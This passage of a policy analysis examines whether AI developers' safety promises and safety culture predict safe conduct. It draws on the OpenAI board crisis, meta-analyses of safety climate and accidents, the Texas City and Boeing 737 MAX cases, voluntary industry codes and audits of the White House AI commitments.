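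The paper caused trouble because Toner also sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman* relays a *New York Times* report on an email in which Altman said the paper had put the company at risk during a federal investigation into a data breach. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic policy work. She later said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her removed, when they were already discussing whether to dismiss him. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative.

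OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. It reinstated him within five days, after staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, a major investor, pressed for his return. Helen Toner lost her seat on the board.

The paper was probably a minor cause of Altman's dismissal. According to Global News, Toner testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that a starting point for the dismissal was an approach from Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for a committee of the new board, blamed a loss of trust between the old board and Altman. According to OpenAI's published summary of the review, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and Altman's conduct did not require it.

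The episode is better evidence about enforcement. The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, about as strong a sanction as a company has, but could not make its decision last. In the condition above, F was large but q turned out to be close to zero, because the staff and an investor had more power in practice than the directors. In an article that Hetzner quotes, Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had just lost the dispute and were hardly neutral, but their experience is a reason not to give a developer credit for an enforcement right without asking who could defeat it.

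### What enforcement can miss

A court or regulator can most easily enforce commitments it can check, and those may be trivial. Wang and colleagues drew questions from the White House commitments, including whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its systems and whether it empowers its trust and safety teams. A judge could settle the first from a web page but would struggle with the second, which is much closer to what outsiders want to know. The private prison contracts that Hart discussed had the same problem, with detailed terms on food and vague ones on violence. If outsiders gave credit only for enforceable items, developers would have a reason to spend money on rewards for finding flaws and neglect their trust and safety teams.

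Penalties also affect what developers are willing to promise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer sees a 30% chance that it will face the $96 million delay. Under a penalty strong enough to make it wait, the promise costs it about $29 million on average. Under a $1 million fine, and with no effect on its reputation, the developer would break the promise and pay, so the promise costs it at most $300,000 on average. If the promise earns $10 million of goodwill, the developer will make it only under the $1 million fine. A government that raises penalties may therefore get fewer or vaguer promises.

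But a developer that would have waited anyway gives up little by promising to wait, so it should be more willing to accept a strong penalty. If its rivals refuse, that is some evidence that they would not have waited, although a careful company might also refuse because it fears that a court would misjudge a technical dispute. Enforcement is also not the only cause of vague wording. Wang and colleagues found that the White House commitments, which carried no penalties, were often vague.

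A harder problem is that a developer can keep a commitment to the letter while the danger grows. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could have released one model after another at GPT-4's level, tested none of them and still kept the commitments. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House set the baseline at each company's own most advanced model, which closed that gap for companies behind the frontier. A developer can also keep running the tests its rules name after its models have outgrown them, as Anthropic found with many of its objective tests for Mythos Preview.

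One response is to give an outside body the power to stop a release instead of enforcing a list of rules, which would remove the need for a written threshold for every hazard. OpenAI's directors had a comparable power over their chief executive, and their attempt to use it failed within a week, but a regulator would not depend on the company's staff and investors for its position. The regulator would still have to judge whether a model was safe enough, often using evidence the developer produced, so its own competence and culture would matter too.

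## Whether measured safety culture predicts accidents in other industries

If safety culture affects conduct, organisations with better cultures should have fewer accidents. Psychologists have tested this in factories, hospitals, mines, oil platforms and nuclear plants, usually by giving workers a questionnaire about safety climate and comparing their answers with injury records. They report the result as a correlation between climate scores and accidents, which can range from −1 to 1. Zero means that the scores don't help predict accidents, and −1 would mean that accidents fell in a perfectly straight line as scores rose.

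### What the pooled studies found

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combines the results of 90 studies of what predicts safe behaviour and accidents at work, drawn from the peer-reviewed literature up to September 2008. This meta-analysis separates one worker's view of the safety climate from the view shared by a team or organisation. The correlation between climate and accidents was −0.14 for individual workers (27 samples, 27,639 people) and −0.39 for groups (13 samples, 421 groups, 95% confidence interval −0.48 to −0.29).

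The group figure matters more for judging a company, and it rests on better data. In the studies of individuals, workers reported 92% of the outcome measures themselves, so someone who disliked their employer might give it a poor climate score and also recall more accidents. In the group studies, 64% of the outcome measures came from archives or outside observers. The correlation was −0.42 in the group samples that used medical or official injury records, so biased self-reports cannot explain the whole link.

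Safety climate correlated more strongly with safe behaviour, such as following procedures and speaking up about hazards, than with accidents. For groups, the correlation with safe behaviour was 0.51. Christian and colleagues had expected such a gap because, in their model, climate affects accidents only indirectly, through what workers know, want and do. Whether an unsafe act hurts anybody also depends on equipment and luck.

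*Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) pooled 203 samples with 186,440 people and compared industries. The job demand that explained most of the variation in outcomes differed by industry. Among the things that help workers, a supportive environment, which includes leadership, help from colleagues and safety climate, explained the most variation in every industry. This suggests that the link between safety climate and outcomes extends beyond one kind of work, but it does not separate the effect of a good safety climate from that of good management in general.

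More recent work has mostly built on these figures. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) is a newer meta-analysis, but it examines what produces a good safety climate and relies on earlier meta-analyses for the link with accidents.

### Which came first, the climate or the accidents

Most of the studies that Christian and colleagues pooled measured safety climate and accidents at about the same time. Many researchers ask workers about the climate today, count injuries over the previous year, and say that climate predicts injuries, even though the injuries came first. A worker who has just seen a colleague break an arm has good reason to give the employer a lower score.

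*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) sorted studies by whether safety climate was measured before or after the injuries, and left out those where the order was unclear. The correlation was −0.24 in the 11 samples (448 groups) where climate was measured first, and −0.29 in the 10 samples (251 groups) where the injuries came first. Past injuries thus predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted future injuries, but Beus and colleagues call the difference very small, and with so few samples it could easily be chance. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found a stronger correlation when climate came first (−0.33) than when injuries did (−0.22), but it combined data on individuals with data on groups.

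The order matters because a third factor may cause both a poor climate score and injuries. In a factory, dangerous old machines could explain many injuries last year, a poor climate score now and many injuries next year. The score would still be a valid warning, but last year's injury record might be an equally good one, and it is cheaper to collect. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) summarise a study that followed hospital staff over five years. It found that a group's climate predicted its members' motivation, which in turn influenced their behaviour. That behaviour predicted the next year's accidents, but climate on its own did not.

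Results also varied widely between settings. Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between climate and later injuries could lie between −0.65 and 0.18, so in some workplaces a better climate may go with slightly more injuries. Workers' perception of management's commitment to safety was the most consistent predictor, with a correlation of −0.30 and a range from −0.41 to −0.18. Climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over longer periods, and the average period was only about nine months.

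There is very little evidence on severe injuries. Only two of the samples that measured safety climate before injuries were restricted to injuries needing more than basic first aid. Their average correlation between climate and injuries was −0.08 before correction for measurement error, compared with −0.24 for samples that included minor injuries. The two samples had only 50 groups between them, so Beus and colleagues could not establish that the difference was real. The result is still some reason to doubt that climate surveys can predict catastrophes.

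Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that workers don't report up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. This fear is probably most common where the safety climate is poor. If so, injury records make the worst workplaces look safer than they are, and the published correlations understate the link between safety climate and injuries.

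### The survey of US nuclear plants

A nuclear plant resembles an AI developer more closely than a factory does, because the most feared accident is very rare and would mainly harm people outside the organization. For *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow and colleagues surveyed random samples of staff at 63 nuclear sites, 97% of those operating in the United States, in the summer of 2010. They received usable answers to questions on nine aspects of culture from 2,876 people, an average of 46 per site.

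None of the plants had a major accident, so Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average score with eleven measures of how well it was running, most of them from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or the industry's safety institute. Six of the eleven correlations with the overall culture score were statistically significant in 2010, the year of the survey, and seven were in 2011. The table gives six of the eleven measures. Lower values are better for each, so a negative correlation means that sites with better culture scores performed better.

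| Measure | Correlation with culture score, 2010 | Correlation with culture score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of the reactor | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety concerns reported to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Level of oversight the regulator imposed | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

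The unweighted average of all eleven correlations is about −0.26 for 2010 and −0.27 for 2011. The survey therefore predicted the next year about as well as it described the current one, which is better than the meta-analyses would suggest.

These correlations do not show whether the survey predicts performance better than a site's past record alone, since a badly run plant tends to be badly run the next year too. A few of the measures also overlap with culture by design. NRC inspectors label some findings with a broader cause, such as poor handling of known problems, and these labels are meant to identify weaknesses like those the survey asked about. Emergency shutdowns and water chemistry are more independent of the survey, and both still correlate with its results.

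Almost everyone surveyed agreed that they were personally responsible for raising safety concerns. The average answer was 6.54 out of 7, and answers to this question had little connection with most of the measures. Answers about cautious decision-making and about whether staff promptly report problems were much more closely related to them. Employees of an AI developer would probably also agree almost unanimously that safety is part of their job, so an outsider would learn very little from asking them that.

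### From a correlation to a prediction

A correlation of −0.3 is hard to picture, but it can be turned into a probability. Take two organisations at random, and ask how often the one with the better culture score is also the safer one. Assume that culture scores and safety are jointly normal, meaning roughly that each follows a bell curve and that they are related in a straight line, with correlation r. (Safety here means having few accidents, so r is positive.) The gap between the two organisations' scores and the gap between their safety levels then also have correlation r. The better scorer is the safer one whenever both gaps point the same way, which happens with probability

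1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Predictions based on the culture score are right about 56% of the time with r = 0.2 and about 60% with r = 0.3, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

| Evidence | Size of correlation | Chance that the better scorer is safer |
|---|---|---|
| Beus and colleagues, climate measured before injuries | 0.24 | 58% |
| Morrow and colleagues, emergency shutdowns a year later | 0.27 | 59% |
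| Morrow and colleagues, emergency shutdowns in the same year | 0.37 | 62% |
| Christian and colleagues, groups, mostly measured at the same time | 0.39 | 63% |

The two figures from meta-analyses are slightly high, because the researchers corrected them for errors in the questionnaires, while an outsider has to use answers that still contain those errors. Without the correction, the figure from Christian and colleagues falls to 0.34, and the chance to 61%. All these percentages are approximate, because many workplaces have no accidents in a given year and so accident counts don't follow a bell curve.

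Scores are more useful for finding bad cases. With r = 0.3, an organisation that scores one standard deviation below average has about a 15% chance of being in the least safe tenth, compared with about 5% for one that scores a standard deviation above average. A regulator with hundreds of sites and few inspectors should use this information. It is less useful to somebody deciding whether to trust a single developer, because a good score only halves the chance that the developer is in the least safe tenth, from 10% to about 5%.

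### Snorre Alpha

In 2004, Statoil operated Snorre Alpha, a floating oil and gas platform in the Norwegian North Sea. On 28 November that year, its crew was pulling pipe out of a well to prepare to drill a new branch, and the movement sucked gas into the well. The well's barriers were inadequate, so the gas escaped through the seabed directly under the platform, where a spark could have ignited it. Helicopters took most of the 216 people on board to safety. A small crew stayed to pump heavy drilling fluid into the well and brought it under control the next day. Nobody was hurt.

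Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority called the blowout one of the most serious incidents ever on the Norwegian shelf. It listed 28 departures from the rules. Staff had not followed the company's own procedures, their risk assessments were poor, managers had been too little involved in the planning, and the work had left the well without the barriers that regulations required.

A safety culture survey on the platform before the blowout was largely favourable. In a 2009 article, the Norwegian researcher Stian Antonsen compared it with the investigation after the blowout and found that the two differed dramatically in how they described the organisation. He therefore doubted that surveys alone can show whether an organisation is prone to a major accident.

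Schein's point about assumptions that members take for granted suggests one possible explanation. A crew used to improvising may sincerely agree that it works safely, because on that platform good workers are expected to improvise well. A questionnaire detects disagreement within a group more easily than a bad habit that everyone shares. Alternatively, the culture may not have been as bad as it later appeared. The investigators knew about the blowout, and they used interviews and documents where the earlier researchers had used a questionnaire, so the two methods might have produced different findings even in a year without an accident.

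One platform is not enough to estimate how often survey scores are misleading. Given the correlations above, a fair number of organisations with good scores should turn out to be unsafe, and Snorre Alpha may be one of them. The case still shows that a good score does not guarantee safety.

### Low injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for hours without letting any out, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed into an old vent stack that opened into the air, and it formed a cloud of vapour. The cloud exploded, killing 15 contract workers in and around temporary trailers nearby and injuring 180 other people.

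The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP had relied on a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe. At the Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

An injury rate mostly reflects slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which a company can reduce with handrails, protective clothing and reminders to drive carefully. These measures don't stop a tower from overflowing. Preventing an explosion takes working instruments, maintenance and engineers who can insist on replacing an old vent stack. These safeguards are expensive, and neglecting them may have no visible result for years. The refinery also had clearer warnings than its injury rate, including three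 deaths in separate major incidents in 2004.

BP had better information about its culture too. In the months before the explosion, the refinery's managers hired a consultancy, Telos, to survey and interview staff, and more than a thousand took part. Telos reported in January 2005 that workers had an exceptional fear of catastrophe. Many hourly workers felt that they could die at work any day.

Texas City is therefore evidence against using injury rates to judge the risk of a major accident, and in favour of asking the workforce. Asking may have worked there and not on Snorre Alpha because Telos interviewed people as well as handing out questionnaires, and because the workers were frightened, whereas the crew on Snorre Alpha apparently was not. A survey will not reveal a danger that none of the staff has noticed. Managers also have to act quickly on the warnings they receive, which BP's did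 not.

### Diagnosing culture after a disaster

After a major accident, investigators very often conclude that the organisation had a poor safety culture. Beus et al. (2019) note that people have attributed both Texas City and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill to poor safety climates. The NRC reports that weak safety culture caused or worsened incidents with radioactive materials in the United States.

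Critics of the concept object that accident investigators find a poor safety culture almost automatically. Investigators know that the accident happened, so every skipped check looks like a symptom of poor culture, and they seldom search as hard through the files of a company that had no accident. The Baker panel is a partial exception because it examined all five of BP's US refineries, not only Texas City, where the explosion happened. It found lapses in discipline, tolerance of serious departures from safe practice and apparent complacency about major hazards at all five.

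Suppose that investigators who looked equally hard at every organisation would find a poor culture at 90% of those that have had a disaster and 60% of those that have not. If one organisation in 1,000 has a disaster each year, an organisation with a poor culture has a yearly chance of about 1.5 in 1,000. Its risk is only 50% above the average, even though 90% of disasters in this example involved a poor culture.

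Kroll and colleagues offer the best reply to the charge of hindsight, arguing that in disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger the hazards were well known beforehand and organisations failed to act on them. Although a memo written before an accident cannot be a product of hindsight, hindsight can still influence which memo people choose as evidence, because every large organisation produces warnings about things that never happen, and people reread old warnings only after an accident.

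The Telos report is stronger evidence than a memo because it assessed the site as a whole before the explosion. But it is famous because of the explosion, and nobody has counted the refineries that received equally alarming reports and then had no disaster. The nuclear study avoids this problem because Morrow and colleagues surveyed nearly every site and collected the scores before the second year's results existed. They found a moderate link, far weaker than accident reports would suggest.

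Researchers could test whether experts can recognize a poor safety culture before an accident happens. They could collect internal records from similar companies, some of which later had a major accident, and remove the names and everything written after a chosen date. Experts would then predict which companies had the accidents. If they did no better than chance, most findings about culture in accident reports would deserve little weight in predicting accidents.

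### How far the results apply to AI developers

Most of the figures above concern injuries to workers, which are frequent enough to count. The AI accidents that matter most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, would be rare or unprecedented, and there are no statistics on them. They would also mostly harm people outside the company. Refinery workers can see some of the hazards they answer survey questions about, and could be hurt by them, while an engineer at an AI company may never learn how a customer misused a model.

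For an AI developer, the equivalent of a low injury rate is evidence that its model rarely gives rude, false or mildly harmful answers. Most users will experience such a model as safe. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model's weights are protected from theft, just as the handrails at Texas City didn't show whether the tower was safe. Different people usually work on harmful answers and weight theft, with different tools.

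The nuclear study suggests that it is better to look at smaller events that could precede a catastrophe. For an AI developer, these might include how often staff bypass a required test, how long a known flaw in a safeguard goes unfixed, and how often a model gets around its restrictions. But AI developers still decide much of what outsiders learn about their failures, whereas American nuclear plants report such events to a regulator under common definitions, and inspectors check them. A careful developer that looks for problems and publishes them could therefore easily appear worse than one that does neither.

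The older studies may understate what a survey of AI developers could show. US nuclear plants use similar technology and answer to the same regulator, so their cultures probably differ less than those of AI companies, and correlations are harder to find among similar organisations. But an AI developer can change very quickly. Forecasts from safety climate surveys weaken over a year or so even in ordinary workplaces, and in that time a developer may hire thousands of people and release several new models.

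Data from AI companies are unlikely to settle the question. If the true correlation were 0.3, a researcher would need about 85 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Only twelve companies had safety frameworks at the end of 2025, and in a sample that small, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant. That is well above the overall correlations between safety climate and accidents that Christian et al. and Beus et al. found.

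## What stated values, voluntary codes and financial pressure do in other industries

Thousands of companies in older industries have advertised their values, signed industry codes and run short of money. Researchers have compared what those companies promised with what their employees thought of them, how much they polluted and how many people they injured.

### Advertised values and what employees see

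Companies can easily claim almost any value on a website, and most large ones claim some. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) found that 85% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, advertised values on their websites, and that 70% claimed integrity or something close to it, such as honesty or accountability. The companies that advertised integrity were no more profitable than the rest and faced class-action lawsuits just as often. Their customers were more satisfied, but that may only mean that companies write these pages with customers in mind.

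Employee reviews are a more direct test of whether a company lives by its values than profits or lawsuits. In *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2020), Sull, Turconi and Sull compared the official values of more than 500 large organisations with 1.2 million employee reviews on Glassdoor. For each of nine common values, they ranked companies within their industry twice, by how much weight the official statement gave the value and by how favourably employees wrote about it. The two rankings were essentially unrelated, and for four of the values, including collaboration and diversity, the correlation was slightly negative.

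Safety was not one of the nine, and people who post reviews may not be typical employees. Still, learning that an AI company lists safety among its values should hardly change an outsider's opinion of it.

Employees' judgement of their managers is more informative. Guiso and colleagues used surveys of about 410,000 full-time employees at 679 companies from the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. They measured integrity with two statements, including "Management's actions match its words". Among the publicly traded companies, an integrity score one standard deviation higher was associated with a Tobin's q (the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets) 0.19 standard deviations higher.

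Happy employees may rate everything highly, so the researchers also controlled for employees' answers about whether their workplace was physically safe, which should have little to do with integrity. The link between integrity and Tobin's q remained. This does not prove that integrity makes companies valuable, since success may also make it easier for managers to keep their word.

### Share listing and integrity

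Guiso and colleagues used the same surveys to compare the cultures of 385 publicly traded companies and 294 private ones. Employees of the public companies rated their managers' integrity 0.21 standard deviations lower, after allowing for industry, region, size and the make-up of the workforce. If scores follow a bell curve, a private company would outscore a similar public one about 56% of the time, so whether a company is public is a weak guide to its managers' integrity.

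The comparison also doesn't show that going public lowers integrity, because companies choose whether to go public, and those that do may have differed beforehand. Guiso and colleagues looked for companies surveyed both before and after going public and found two. Employees' ratings fell sharply at one and rose slightly at the other.

Some of their other results are relevant to AI developers, many of which have venture funding and are still run by their founders. Public companies once backed by venture capital scored higher on integrity than other public companies, and the researchers report no drop for this group. Having a founder on the board made no detectable difference. Companies in which one shareholder held at least 5% scored lower, and those with highly paid chief executives scored higher. The researchers suggest that a powerful chief executive who wants to protect integrity can do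 so at the expense of short-term profit. An outsider would then need to know what the chief executive wants, which is hard to find out.

### Codes of conduct with and without enforcement

A code of conduct is more specific than a list of values, and a company can discipline people who break it. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, pooled more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work. Merely having a code made no detectable difference once they accounted for other features of the organisation, but people made fewer unethical choices where the organisation enforced its code.

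*Good apples in good barrels* cautions that the finding on enforcement rests on a limited number of studies. It also argues that conscientious people respond more to enforcement, in which case penalties and good character would strengthen each other. Another meta-analysis, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, finds positive effects from codes themselves, from enforcement and from the support of top managers. The two meta-analyses disagree about unenforced codes but agree that enforcement helps. Much of this research relies on what individuals say about their own choices, often in invented situations, but one person seldom decides alone whether to launch a product.

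### Responsible Care

The chemical industry came closer to a full trial of a voluntary safety policy. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans' opinion of the whole industry fell. In response, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

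Responsible Care resembled today's AI safety frameworks in several ways. Companies set their own targets, chose how to meet them and assessed their own progress in an annual report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by 2000, when King and Lenox evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

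King and Lenox used a federal register in which US factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, so they could compare members with non-members and the years before the programme with the years after it.

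In the main comparison, members improved their relative emissions slightly more slowly than non-members, by about 0.11 standard deviations of the yearly change. For total emissions, the yearly rate of improvement after 1990 rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 points among members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a visitor to a member's factory would have seen real progress and might easily have credited the programme.

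Companies that joined were already larger, better known and more polluting for their line of business than those that did not. King and Lenox think some joined for protection, because membership made a poor performer look like everyone else. To account for lasting differences between companies, the researchers also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Few companies did either, so this is a weak test. The evidence that the programme did not reduce emissions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

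Accidents, rather than emissions, had ruined the industry's reputation. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that members' plants had fewer accidents than one would otherwise expect. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If so, a voluntary AI policy would work better against theft of a model's weights, which seriously harms the developer, than against harms to other people.

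King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the US nuclear industry's safety institute, which had far fewer members and worked in an industry where regulation limited competition. The institute could also turn to the federal regulator. It twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry later moved in that direction. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the industry had by then replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

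### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Some companies keep their voluntary promises, and regulators strongly influence which ones do. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) tracked US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to learn when those that had committed to regulate themselves went on to comply better. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

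These two results are consistent if close inspection makes a willing company keep its promise, while a company that promises only to escape a penalty stops trying once the threat has passed. The second result also supports considering intent, because a company's reason for making a promise matters. An AI developer that published a safety policy before any law required one might deserve more credit than one that waited, provided somebody is now checking both.

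Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through on their promises to self-regulate. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. They studied facilities that had chosen to make promises, so unmeasured differences between managers may explain part of the pattern. This matters less for prediction, because a poor record is a warning sign regardless of the cause.

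### Profits, cash and earnings forecasts

Financial pressure raises what a company gains by cutting corners, which is G in the condition qF + R ≥ G. Researchers looked for this effect early on in airlines, because the US government records both their accounts and their accidents. Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines, particularly smaller ones, had higher rates of accidents and incidents.

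A crash also reduces profits, so Rose related each year's accidents to earlier profits. This deals with reverse causation, but bad managers may both lose money and neglect maintenance. Low profits would then be a symptom of bad management rather than a cause of accidents, though an outsider could still use them as a warning sign.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, linked injury records from US workplaces to the finances of the companies that owned them, and found higher injury rates where companies carried more debt. They then looked for changes in cash that were unrelated to how well a company managed safety. In 2004, for example, Congress temporarily cut the tax on foreign profits that companies brought home, which gave multinationals cash that didn't depend on how well they ran their American factories. Other companies had long-term debt that happened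 to fall due when credit became scarce in the financial crisis. Injuries fell after companies gained cash and rose after they lost it. Since the companies had not chosen the timing, this is better evidence than Rose's that a shortage of money itself makes work more dangerous.

Investors' expectations can also put pressure on a company that has plenty of cash. A listed company's share price may fall if it misses analysts' earnings forecast even slightly. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that injury rates were about 5 to 15% higher at companies that met or just beat the forecast than at those that missed it or beat it comfortably.

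The comparison assumes that a company that beats its forecast by a cent resembles one that misses by a cent, except that its managers may have tried harder to meet the forecast. Caskey and Ozel found signs of how they did it, including heavier workloads and cuts in discretionary spending. But this was not a randomised experiment, and a busy quarter could produce both a good result and more injuries. The link between narrowly beating a forecast and injuries was stronger where unions were weaker and where injury claims had less effect on a company's insurance premiums. A company under pressure seems to economise on safety mainly where it faces weaker consequences, as people who rely on enforcement would expect.

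These effects are real but modest. If 4% of a company's workers are injured in an ordinary year, a 10% increase raises the figure to 4.4%. That is serious across a whole economy, but it would hardly help an outsider guess which company will have the next accident.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Averages also don't show how much pressure can affect a single decision. Boeing had one of the best engineering reputations in the world, and it listed integrity, quality and safety among its "enduring values", as the MIT Sloan Management Review article points out. Two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

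Boeing launched the MAX in 2011, months after Airbus began selling a more fuel-efficient version of its competing A320. Boeing updated the old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so engineers added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In its final form, MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

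The main account of Boeing's decisions is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. One of the MAX's selling points was that pilots of older 737s would not need expensive simulator training to fly it. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $150 million on that contract alone.

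The committee's staff traced several decisions to this goal. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful and asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. Boeing also did not give the FAA the results of a 2012 simulator session in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, long enough to lose the aircraft.

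Some employees did object. In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, warned that exhausted workers were making mistakes and urged the head of the programme to stop production. Boeing continued production. In an internal survey in 2016, two years before the first crash, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived undue pressure. This question was narrower than asking staff whether they feel responsible for safety, and the people answering it had the power to hold up approval.

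One party's staff wrote the report, with hindsight. Other official investigators spread the blame more widely. Indonesia's transport safety committee listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor and errors by maintenance staff and crew. An expert panel that the US Department of Transportation set up concluded in 2020 that the FAA had followed its established certification process, which, if correct, is a reason to doubt the process.

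Boeing had enforceable duties. It needed the FAA's approval to sell the aircraft, but it deceived the officials who decided on pilot training. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its life without a fix. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. Boeing's legal duties did little here because the regulator depended on the company for information and hesitated to use its power.

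In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Most of that was compensation to airlines, and $243.6 million was a criminal fine. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, so the company had a strong financial interest in avoiding the crashes. The most likely explanation is that managers who were aware of the $150 million did not expect to lose $20 billion. Financial risk restrains a company only as far as its managers expect the loss, and schedule pressure may lead them to expect too little. Prosecutors said in 2024 that Boeing had broken the settlement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme, but in 2025 they asked a judge to dismiss the case, and he did.

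### AI developers that depend on outside capital

A frontier developer needs billions of dollars for computing before it knows what a model will earn. If Cohn and Wardlaw's result carries over, its safeguards are more likely to weaken when money is scarce, for example after a failed funding round or when large debts fall due. Outsiders can spot these events more easily than a change in culture. Caskey and Ozel's result suggests that the risk may also rise in the weeks before a listed developer reports its earnings, when delaying a release could mean missing a forecast.

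Going public is a weaker warning sign by itself. The gap in integrity between public and private companies was small, and a private developer that has to raise money every year already faces pressure from investors. A listed company also has to disclose more, which may help outsiders check its promises. The best evidence would come from asking a developer's staff the same questions before and after it lists, including whether managers do what they say. The first survey would need to take place well before the listing, because the months of preparation may already change how managers behave.

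The comparison with older industries is weak in several ways. Injured factory workers can complain, strike or claim compensation. Strangers harmed by a misused model would have less power over the developer, so AI developers under financial pressure may cut safety spending more deeply than factories do. A shortage of money can also reduce risk, because a developer may be unable to train its most dangerous model, whereas a factory keeps running the same machines with less maintenance. A rich developer could take better precautions with each model and still create more risk in total.

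Responsible Care is an imperfect guide too. The public could not tell one chemical company from another, which let poor performers hide among better ones. There are few AI developers, and journalists and researchers watch each of them, so a developer that neglects its promises is easier to identify. In that respect AI resembles the nuclear industry, where self-regulation worked better. But nuclear operators faced limited competition and had a regulator that could shut down their plants.

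## Whether AI developers have kept their safety promises

AI developers have been making public safety promises since 2023, and outsiders have now been able to check some of them. In the widest check, Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments. The average was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

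### The White House and Seoul commitments

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues relied on what companies had published, and gave no point on a question when they found no suitable document or thought the evidence too thin. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven without telling anybody. Companies are especially likely to keep quiet about how they secure model weights, because a detailed account would help a thief. Some of the companies also developed few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

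A point doesn't prove good conduct either, because the companies wrote the documents and nobody outside checked whether they were true. A company could also score without doing anything new, for example if it already paid outsiders for finding flaws. The 53% measures how much companies disclosed, and the share of promises they kept could be higher or lower. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report some months after making such commitments, listing what they did for each one and what they would not have done otherwise.

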